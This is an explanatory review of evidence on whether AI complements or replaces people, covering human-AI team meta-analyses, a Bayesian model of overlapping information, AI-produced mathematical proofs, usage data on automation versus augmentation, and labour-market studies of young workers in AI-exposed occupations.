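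| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern had barely changed, even though the technology was much better. The loss against the better partner looks larger than before, but the uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal and the tasks differed, so this is not evidence that teams are getting worse.

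Dividing the work was associated with better results on both tests. This time there were enough studies to make chance a less likely explanation, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments. Studies where people and AI divided the work may also have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more skilled participants, and the more features researchers compare, the more likely one is to look important by chance. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no clear effect.

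The negative result is based on much less data than the positive one. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone, and they supplied 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes. Researchers who test the AI alone may be studying tasks on which they expect it to do well. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. For the positive result, small experiments reported larger gains than big ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

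The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review is slow, so many of these experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. AI agents read the papers, and a model from a different company checked their work on 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched theirs for 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the data. The researchers' own checks were about as small, so mistakes could remain, but there is no sign of errors that would turn a loss into a gain.

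Neither analysis shows that AI should work without people. A hospital or a court may need a person to decide for legal or ethical reasons, and then the relevant test is whether that person does better with AI than alone. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. In MIT Sloan, Michelle Vaccaro advises organisations to test the person, the AI and the combination separately, because they tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work.

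### Why good advice can make a decision worse

A person can always ignore an AI, so it may seem odd that listening to one should ever do harm. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, which supplied the mathematical account of when synergy can occur, divides the effect of AI on a person's decisions into two parts:

benefit of AI = value it adds to what the person already knows − loss from using it badly

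The first part depends on *information overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be excellent on its own and still give the expert almost no new information.

The second part could come from many bad habits. The model focuses on *correlation neglect*, treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly raise the alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them raises the alarm, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If both do so for unrelated reasons, it rises to 83%. But if both reacted to the same smudge on the same X-ray, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks this will be 83% sure and may start a treatment that the patient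 very probably doesn't need.

To see what happens as AI improves, take a surveyor who estimates the sale price of a house. The surveyor has 100 equally useful clues, such as the state of the roof, and everyone's general knowledge of local prices is worth another 100. The AI has n clues, of which the surveyor already knows s. The model measures the average squared error, so smaller is better. If that error is 100 for somebody who knows only local prices, then:

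surveyor alone = 10,000 / 200 = 50

AI alone = 10,000 / (100 + n)

surveyor with AI = 10,000 × (1/T + 2s/T²), where T = 200 + n

In the last formula, T is the amount of evidence the surveyor *believes* there is, with the shared clues counted twice, and 2s/T² is the penalty for the overlap. With 100 clues for the AI, 60 of them shared, T is 300 and the error is 33.3 + 13.3 = 46.7 after rounding, which is lower than the error of 50 that each partner would have alone.

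The last column of the table is for a surveyor who allows for the overlap perfectly. For them, the AI's advice is worth (1 − λ)² / (1/n − λ²/100) new clues, where λ is the overlap s/n. In the same example, that is 25 clues. The AI has 40 clues that the surveyor lacks, but some of their value is lost because it reports a single estimate rather than the clues themselves.

| Overlap | AI's clues (shared) | Surveyor alone | AI alone | Surveyor with AI | Surveyor with perfect use of AI |
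|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 (20) | 50 | 50 | **37.8** | 37.5 |
| 20% | 400 (80) | 50 | **20** | 21.1 | 19.8 |
| 60% | 20 (12) | **50** | 83.3 | 50.4 | 49.2 |
| 60% | 100 (60) | 50 | 50 | **46.7** | 44.4 |
| 60% | 150 (90) | 50 | **40** | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| 80% | 50 (40) | **50** | 66.7 | 52.8 | 49.3 |
| 80% | 120 (96) | 50 | **45.5** | 50.0 | 45.3 |

Bold type marks the best of the three realistic arrangements, and the pattern depends on the overlap.

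When the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps, because most of what it adds is new. The team does better than the AI alone until the AI becomes very strong. At an overlap of 20%, that takes about 311 clues, more than three times as many as the surveyor has.

With an overlap of 60%, a weak AI does slight harm because the surveyor mostly hears familiar evidence and becomes too sure of it. Once the AI has more than 40 clues, the new information outweighs this harm, and the team performs best until the AI has about 121 clues.

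In this example, synergy never happens above 75%. The surveyor should work alone while the AI has fewer than 100 clues, and the AI should work alone once it has more.

The row with 150 clues reproduces the puzzle in the meta-analyses. The AI adds information that could cut the surveyor's error by 10.3, but double counting wastes 3.6 of that, leaving an improvement of 6.7. The surveyor does much better than before but still worse than the AI. This match with the meta-analyses doesn't prove that correlation neglect caused the losses in actual experiments. People might also have ignored good advice out of pride or accepted bad advice because they were tired. Later research still needs to measure the overlap in real work.

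### Whether the AI always wins in the end

In the model, if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, leaving the decision to the AI eventually becomes the best choice in all of these patterns. Supporters of complementary AI can answer that people do learn. The Max Planck Institute's reanalysis of earlier experiments suggests that researchers have underestimated how much people improve with practice. A surveyor who used the AI's advice perfectly would never do worse than the AI, and training or a better screen layout might bring surveyors closer to that. For example, the screen could show only what is missing from the surveyor's notes, and developers could train the AI to predict what surveyors tend to miss.

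That answer is correct, but the gain is small. In the three rows where the AI wins, perfect use of the surveyor's input would reduce the AI's error by at most 1%, from 20 to 19.8. Few customers would pay a surveyor's fee for that. The surveyor adds so little because the AI already has between 80 and 96 of the surveyor's 100 clues.

A better answer is that some clues may stay out of the AI's reach. The result assumes that the AI can keep gathering clues until it does better alone, but in the model it can draw only on the ones available to it. Suppose records and photographs contain 250 clues, and the surveyor knows 50 of them. The surveyor gets another 50 from visiting the house, smelling the damp and hearing the neighbours. The overlap is 50/250, or 20%, so the AI would need about 311 clues to do better alone, but it runs out at 250. Its error is then 28.6, against 27.2 for the surveyor using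 it, even with the usual double counting. The partnership lasts until somebody finds a way to record the damp and the neighbours, which cheap sensors and cameras are good at doing.

So for work of this kind, whether AI remains a complement depends less on how capable it becomes than on whether people still have information it lacks. A family doctor who has known a patient for twenty years probably has such information, but an analyst who works only from documents on a company's servers may not.

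The model also covers only a single estimate, which a person makes after hearing the AI's opinion. It assumes that the surveyor knows exactly how reliable both partners are and makes only one kind of mistake. It leaves out the value of people's time and the option of dividing the work, for example by having the AI search the records while the surveyor inspects the roof, although dividing the work did best in the 2026 analysis. Margondai and colleagues draw a related conclusion from the experiments, that people should spend less effort producing the work and more on specifying and checking it. They add that this shift has barely appeared in data from real workplaces.

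### When two sets of mistakes cancel out

Other theorists have looked for conditions that do not depend on clues and estimates. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) considers rules that combine two answers according to how confident each partner is. Under these rules, a team can beat its better member only if the partners' mistakes do not coincide too often. If both partners are right in 80 cases out of 100 and wrong in the same 20, no way of combining their answers will get more than 80 right. If they are wrong in different cases, at least one of them is always right, and the team can improve by working out which answer to trust.

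Their formula for how much coincidence is too much deserves less trust, because it is exact only for partners who barely do better than guessing, and their worked example applies it to radiologists who are right 75% of the time. Their result also doesn't cover discussions in which the partners reach an answer neither had at first.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) studied how often people and AI identify and correct each other's errors. In seven sets of clinical data, they found that doctors corrected the AI less when it was much more accurate than they were, a pattern they call a "dominance trap". This would help explain the losses with a stronger AI in the 2024 analysis. It also suggests that synergy can become harder to achieve even while the AI still makes mistakes a doctor could have caught. They also found that a team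 could succeed even if its doctors sometimes trusted the AI too much, as long as the doctors and the AI tended to go wrong on different patients.

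## 2025 and 2026: how much useful work AI does without people

A doctor who corrects an AI is useful only while the AI makes mistakes that a doctor can spot. Some supporters of complementary AI expect AI to keep making such mistakes because of where its abilities come from. If they are right, AI should need people for any work that is really new.

Ken Archer, a product manager, and Harald Wiltsche, a professor, make a detailed case for this in their paper *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence in Natural Intelligence*, which they summarised in the article Microsoft published in May 2026. They draw on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, the study of how things appear to us in experience.

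### An intelligence that starts from human language

*Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, by Wiltsche and Archer, begins its argument with someone looking at a car. The shades of red and the outline keep changing as the person walks around it, but they see a single car throughout without having to think about it. Then they notice a scratch and stop. Now they see the car as a thing with properties (it is red, smooth and damaged), and they can put that into a sentence. The sentence expresses a structure that perception had already supplied.

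Human writing contains an enormous number of such sentences. A language model learns how the concepts in them tend to go together, so it can write sensibly about cars without having walked around one. Archer and Wiltsche mean this when they write that AI "presupposes" human intelligence. They accept that the result is genuine intelligence, though not the kind people have.

Archer and Wiltsche explain AI's failures in the same way. A model that only continues text has nothing to check its output against, whereas a person who misremembers the colour of a car can go and look. The model may therefore produce falsehoods as fluently as truths, which researchers call hallucination. It also works with relations between concepts that people have already put into words, so it should struggle to form new ones. They point to research in which larger models improved much faster at fluency and recall than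 at combining concepts in unfamiliar ways.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the argument's claim about where their abilities came from is hard to dispute. But its claim about what AI will never do doesn't follow from that. Mathematicians also learn from other people's writing, and some go on to prove things that nobody had written down.

Archer and Wiltsche would probably answer that mathematicians live in a world that corrects them, but developers can give software a source of correction too. A model that writes code can run it and get an error message, and a model that writes proofs can send them to Lean, a program that rejects any step that does not follow from earlier ones. By practising in much the same way, AlphaGo became better than the people whose games it had learned from.

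Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, traces the wider dispute about language models to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are. Test results alone probably can't settle whether a model understands the concepts it combines. It is easier to test whether the model can combine them in new and correct ways, and mathematics suits such tests because experts can usually tell a new idea from an old one.

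### New mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture concerns problems where finding the best answer takes too long, so people settle for a good one. An example is splitting a club into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A well-known method guarantees separating about 88% as many pairs as the best split would. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a huge family of problems that look hard turns out to be easy.

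Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for many years. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), passed on her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She said the proof introduces a completely new construction. She also found much of it unclear, and told him, "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics."

A new construction that solves a famous problem is strong evidence against the structural limit. This proof seems to be a clear example of a new combination of concepts. Archer and Wiltsche could reply that the model only recombined ideas from earlier papers, but most human proofs do that too.

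A result about matrix multiplication fits their account even less well. Matrices are tables of numbers, and much of scientific computing consists of multiplying them. If both tables double in height and width, the method students learn takes eight times as many steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes about seven times as many. Since then, researchers have wanted to know how low this factor can go for very large tables. It can't be below four, because doubling the height and width gives four times as many numbers to read.

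Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues often told him with extreme confidence that the answer was four. OpenAI's AI proved that it is 2 to the power of 9/4, or about 4.8. It found the fast method in October and proved in November that no method can do better. Aaronson had not expected the second proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, probably the most famous open problem in computer science. The AI proved something that many experts had believed to be false, which suggests that it can do more than extend what people have already written.

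People contributed to these results in different ways. The mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which has consequences for how prime numbers are spaced. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). In December, a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects in number theory. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, according to Radar Digital's report. That sounds more like a partnership, but it's unclear how far the agents would have got without him.

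In all these cases, people had already stated the problem, often decades earlier, and had invented the concepts it uses. AI was carrying out a purpose that people had set, so these results are consistent with describing it as execution-oriented. But some researchers saw it as a rival. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish their own milestone result before it came out.

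Archer and Wiltsche's *AI is Not Artificial* also concludes that AI is not beyond our understanding, because it presupposes human intelligence. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by anyone yet. People may well catch up, and in the meantime they can rely on any proof that comes with a Lean certificate. But a result can start from human ideas and still be very hard for people to follow.

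Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software such as Lean can check the answer. Success at proofs is therefore weaker evidence about work such as writing a marketing plan, which software can't check in this way and where mistakes take months to show up.

### Easy questions that AI still gets wrong

Archer and Wiltsche make a stronger case about perception. Models that combine language with vision can often label a picture correctly but then reason badly about the objects in it and their parts. The two philosophers connect this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's old observation that abstract reasoning is fairly easy for machines, while things people do effortlessly are very hard for them. In their example, a model can explain a principle of quantum physics but can't reliably count the objects in a simple image.

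But better engineering seems able to reduce this weakness. In the results that accompany Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1, though it still missed more than a quarter of the test.

Small error rates matter most when AI works alone for a long time. If an agent copies twenty figures from scanned invoices and has an independent 97% chance of reading each one correctly, it gets all twenty right only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). A bookkeeper who compares the total with the bank statement would catch most of the batches with errors. A second program could make the same comparison, so the checking doesn't necessarily require a person.

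### How people use AI in practice

People may keep control of work that AI could do alone, or hand over work that it does badly. The Anthropic Economic Index, which the company has published since early 2025, tracks how people use its model Claude. A privacy-preserving system takes samples of conversations, and Claude itself sorts them into five types:

| Type | What the user does | Anthropic's label |
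|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and sends back corrections, such as "make it more casual" | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on something together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

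These labels differ from the usual meaning of the words. Someone who asks how compound interest works counts as augmented, even if Claude has replaced a tutor. Someone who sends an email back three times for a better tone counts as automated, even though they were involved throughout.

Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for conversations on Claude's website and apps:

| Month | Augmented | Automated | Directive (part of automated) |
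|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

(Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives 57% for the first month.) When automation overtook augmentation in August, people seemed to be starting to hand over whole tasks as the models improved. By November they had partly moved back to augmentation, perhaps because new features such as memory made it easier to work with Claude over a longer period. Anthropic still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, but in February 2026 it found that the augmented share had risen slightly again.

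A bit more than half of chat use is augmented by Anthropic's definition, with no steady trend in either direction. By contrast, most traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software was automated in 2025. The automated share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but this traffic was still far more likely than chat to consist of plain instructions. Two uses had at least doubled their share of it in three months. One was sales work, such as researching possible customers and drafting emails to them, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing investments.

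Programmers have also been moving their coding from chat to more automated products, which can make chat look more collaborative even if people collaborate with AI no more than before. Suppose 50 of 100 chat conversations are augmented and 50 are automated. If 20 of the automated ones move to another product, the augmented share of chat rises from 50% to 63% (50 of 80).

### The same blog post, with and without a person

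In June 2026 Anthropic compared the same kinds of work in different products. Half of the people who wrote a blog post or article in its chat products went through at least 13 rounds of exchange with Claude. Requests were similar in Claude Code, where Claude works as an agent, but the typical session that produced a post or article contained a single human prompt.

Anthropic also rated how much of the decision-making users left to Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more of the same task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code sessions used the most capable models far more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when both products ran on the same type of model.

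This is a problem for the idea that AI by nature complements people. The same model can help someone write in one product and write for them in another, and the product's design seems to matter more than the model. The users also differ. Someone who writes blog posts in a tool made for programmers may be unusually keen to delegate, or may have given Claude a folder of notes to start from.

Other findings favour the claim. Anthropic compared conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with those from the worst-paid third. In the better-paid group, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. So people stayed involved in the more valuable work even as Claude did more of it. The February report also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months worked with it more collaboratively than newer users did. Their conversations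 succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 to 4 points more when Anthropic compared similar tasks. But Anthropic used Claude to judge success, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it before six months.

All these figures count conversations, so they are a poor measure of how much work AI does. If nine augmented chats each save somebody five minutes, and one automated agent session does what would take a person eight hours, then 91% of the work is automated even though 90% of the conversations are augmented. Agents that run for hours make this distortion larger every year.

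The labels also leave out what happens after the conversation. A translator may spend an hour correcting a translation labelled "automated". The index will also record augmentation if a landlord exchanges twenty messages with Claude about a contract that a solicitor used to write.

Anthropic tried to fill some of these gaps by surveying about 9,700 regular users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks on its own within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI can do today about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the particular situation, which resembles what a surveyor learns by visiting the house. But people would like to believe this about their own jobs, and the sample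 is far from typical, since about 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

### Whole projects for paying clients

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures this more directly. It tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Fable 5.1 17.9%, so about half of the rise since October 2025 came from Fable 5.2 alone.

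AI still fails on most of these projects, but a client may gain by trying it first. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, the AI costs $20, and it takes $60 worth of somebody's time to check the result. If the client always tries the AI and hires the freelancer only when it fails, the average cost per project is

$20 + $60 + (share of failures × $600)

| AI's success rate | Average cost per project |
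|---|---|
| No AI, freelancer only | $600 |
| 2.5% | $665 |
| 41.3% | $432 |

At these prices, trying the AI pays off if it succeeds on more than about 13% of projects. Between October 2025 and November 2026, trying it went from wasting money to cutting costs by more than a quarter, and the freelancer went from doing all of the projects to doing 59%. This assumes the client can recognise bad work. A client who can't tell whether an architect's drawing is safe to build from benefits much less from a 41.3% success rate.

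The index fits one part of the claim very well, because each project starts with a client who wants something and the AI carries it out. But when the AI succeeds, it both extends what the client can do and takes over everything the freelancer did.

Doing a project is also easier than holding a job. Fable 5.2 and other models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A freelance project comes with written instructions and ends when the client accepts the result, but an employee often has to work out what needs doing.

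## 2022 to 2026: what has happened to jobs

People in their first job usually do less of that working out. A senior colleague gives them a defined task and checks the result, much as a client does with a freelancer. An AI that can complete projects but can't do a whole job might therefore reduce the need for beginners without replacing experienced staff.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this pattern in records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They first published results in August 2025, and their August 2026 revision includes data through June 2026. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any given month.

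The three economists sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Their main measure uses GPT-4's ratings of how well language models could handle the tasks in each occupation. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed. The ratings measure what AI could do in an occupation, so workers can count as "exposed" even if their employer has never bought an AI product.

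### Young workers in the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the economy. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% even in the most exposed group.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers had no comparable gap.

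The 19% gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into highly exposed occupations, not because a fifth of these workers lost their jobs. About half of the gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations. Exposed young workers did not leave their jobs more often than before. Departures have become rarer for everyone since 2022, and among young people they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones.

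The first version of the study had a headline figure of 13%, which is not comparable with the 19%. The 13% came from a statistical model that compared groups of workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm, such as a lost contract. The 19% is not adjusted in this way. By the newer, simpler measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next eleven months.

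The within-firm estimate has become less secure. The economists have improved how they match job titles to exposure ratings and now fill in missing occupations. With the original filters and the new data, the estimated decline for the most exposed group is about 5%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed group is about 12%, and that result has held up.

Base pay has hardly changed. Among people who stayed at the same firm, pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, but this was not limited to young workers. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. The data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up more of people's income in well-paid exposed jobs. Employers are also often reluctant to cut wages.

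Theory does not clearly predict the effect on pay either. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that when machines take over a job's simple tasks, fewer people may do the job but those who remain may earn more. When machines take over the expert tasks, as navigation software did for taxi drivers, pay may fall. If AI is doing some of both, the effects could cancel out.

### Where AI substitutes and where it complements

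Brynjolfsson and colleagues also examined how people use AI in each occupation. They used the Anthropic Economic Index, which labels conversations with Claude as automation or augmentation. They treated automation as a sign that AI substitutes for workers, and augmentation as a sign that it complements them.

Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less where the automation share was one standard deviation higher. The link weakened with age and almost disappeared for people over 40. Employment of older workers grew slightly faster where the augmentation share was higher, by 2.4 points for ages 41 to 49 and 1.5 points for ages 50 and over.

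This is roughly what Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" would predict, but the result for AI that complements workers is shaky. The augmentation share made no clear difference among the youngest workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a project Brynjolfsson directs, also found no clear relationship between that share and young people's employment. Employment seems to be flat or rising where people use AI collaboratively, but there is little evidence that such use creates jobs for beginners.

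The labels are also poorly suited to the question because they come from one company's chat logs, which don't record whether AI made the user's work more valuable or reduced the firm's need for trainees. The first labels date from 2025, after some of the decline had already happened, so cause and effect could be reversed, with staff handing more tasks to AI because their office had stopped hiring juniors.

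### How much of the gap comes from AI

In their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They tested other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed groups of occupations in firms whose records go back to 2018. The table shows the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth |
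|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

The −9 is borderline statistically significant, and the −8 is too uncertain to rule out zero. Education could account for half of the gap, but it's unclear how much of that half is due to AI. If the pandemic harmed the education of recent graduates, or firms wanted fewer graduates for some other reason, the smaller figure is closer to AI's real effect. But if AI mainly replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. These cases are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates.

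Researchers also disagree about whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring that some have linked to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job adverts and found that it does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same test on the payroll data and got the opposite result.

Some of the trend began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the early-pandemic boom, which was over by November 2022, but that doesn't explain the other 17 points.

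AI is a plausible cause, but probably not of all 17 points. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that language models could do little in 2022. In a February 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that, with their broadest set of adjustments, the decline in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that the earlier declines probably had other causes. The 19% figure is measured from November 2022, so it probably includes some of those declines.

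The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed group by 13.2 percentage points at ADP's firms, but by only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The two sources agree well for professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23.1 points at ADP's firms and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers fell behind by 7.4 points at ADP's firms but pulled ahead by 24.5 in the survey.

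Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain part of this. But the payroll sample has too many large firms and no new firms, so some young people may have found work with employers outside it.

### Studies that find little or no effect

The payroll study can't compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, because ADP's data are anonymous. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) could do this for Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared the changes among chatbot users with the changes among non-users.

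Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimated effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits did not earn more or work fewer hours as a result. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or dismiss people differently from other workplaces.

Work inside those workplaces had changed considerably, however. Where employers encouraged chatbots and provided tools and training, 93% of workers had used one at work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the saved time on other tasks. Where employers showed some initiative, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect new tasks to support demand for workers. So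 far, the new tasks seem to have changed what Danish employees do at work, but not their paid hours.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found the American pattern of falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. But firms that had adopted chatbots were not driving the decline, which seriously weakens the simplest explanation, that companies buy AI and then stop hiring juniors.

French data look similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Departures have fallen too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily is not clearly different from that at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

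In the United States, most studies of the whole labour market find that AI has had very little effect on jobs. Researchers working with the Budget Lab at Yale measured how much the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should have been working in the occupations most at risk, but the researchers found broad stability (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*).

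The pattern in unemployment is similar. According to SIEPR, the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 for workers in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 for those in the least exposed. Only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey said AI had affected their employment, and gains were as common as losses. Among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, firms that adopted AI grew their workforce by 10% in two years. Ramp's customers are not typical, though, and a firm that is already growing can more easily afford new software.

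Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined whether AI had raised their unemployment by the summer of 2026. It compared June, July and August with the same months of the previous four years, because graduates' unemployment always rises in summer. Recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. The result was the same when the comparison included graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one.

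The share of national income that goes to owners of capital has continued to rise, as displacement theory would predict, but the rise began long before chatbots. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also sees no break in productivity growth that would point to a sudden change.

### How these results could fit together

Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry about a small group of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the lab's payroll sample in November 2022, and about 57% of young workers' jobs were in the two most exposed groups. The 21-point difference between −11% and +10% therefore amounts to about 0.9% of all jobs (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21). A study of total employment could easily miss a difference that small, especially if firms hired older people for some of the work.

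The payroll study and Fairlie and Wu could also both be right, because the first measures employment in exposed occupations and the second measures unemployment. If a graduate who wanted to be a programmer works in a shop instead, the payroll data show one fewer software developer, but the graduate is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so the lack of a significant rise in unemployment doesn't rule out a moderate one.

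Dates matter as well. The Danish data end in December 2024, before companies used agents widely, and the American gap has grown since then.

None of this explains why young workers in Denmark did no worse at firms that had adopted chatbots than at other firms. AI may have had little to do with the decline there. Or it may also affect firms that don't use it, for example because they lose customers to firms that do, or put off hiring because they expect to need fewer people soon. If so, comparing the two groups of firms would miss part of the effect. Studies also identify adopters differently. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found a sharp decline in junior employment at American firms that adopted AI, but they identified those firms from job adverts that mention AI skills, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard asked the workers.

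Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls claims about harm to particular groups of workers premature. That seems right for claims that AI is responsible, but the weakness in hiring is harder to dismiss, since young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind in American, Danish and French data.

### Textbook knowledge, experience and the supply of experts

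AI can lead firms to hire fewer beginners even though it helped beginners most in the early trials. Those trials changed workers' tools but not who was employed. Outside a trial, an employer can also give the tool to a senior colleague and not hire the beginner.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest one reason employers might do that. *Codified* knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as the rules for valuing a company's stock. *Tacit* knowledge comes from practice, such as an auditor's sense that a client's figures are a little too neat. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge. A new graduate has mostly codified knowledge, while an experienced colleague has both kinds and can use AI's output with better judgement.

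To test this, the economists had an OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on each kind of knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older people's grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second result holds after they adjust for the share of graduates. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether young people's employment grew more slowly because of codified knowledge or because of education in general.

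If the hypothesis is right, AI could complement today's experts and still leave fewer of them in future. Suppose a profession takes on 100 beginners a year. Half leave within five years, and the other half become experts and work for another 25. In the long run the profession has 50 × 25 = 1,250 experts. If firms cut hiring to 80 beginners a year, 40 become experts instead of 50:

| Years after the cut | Experts |
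|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 1,000 |

For the first five years the firms save money and nothing seems wrong. After ten years they have lost only 4% of their experts, and the full 20% loss takes thirty years. No single firm has much reason to prevent this loss, because a trainee may leave for a competitor once trained. Beginners used to help pay for their training by doing simple tasks while they learned. If AI does those tasks more cheaply, training looks more like a pure expense.

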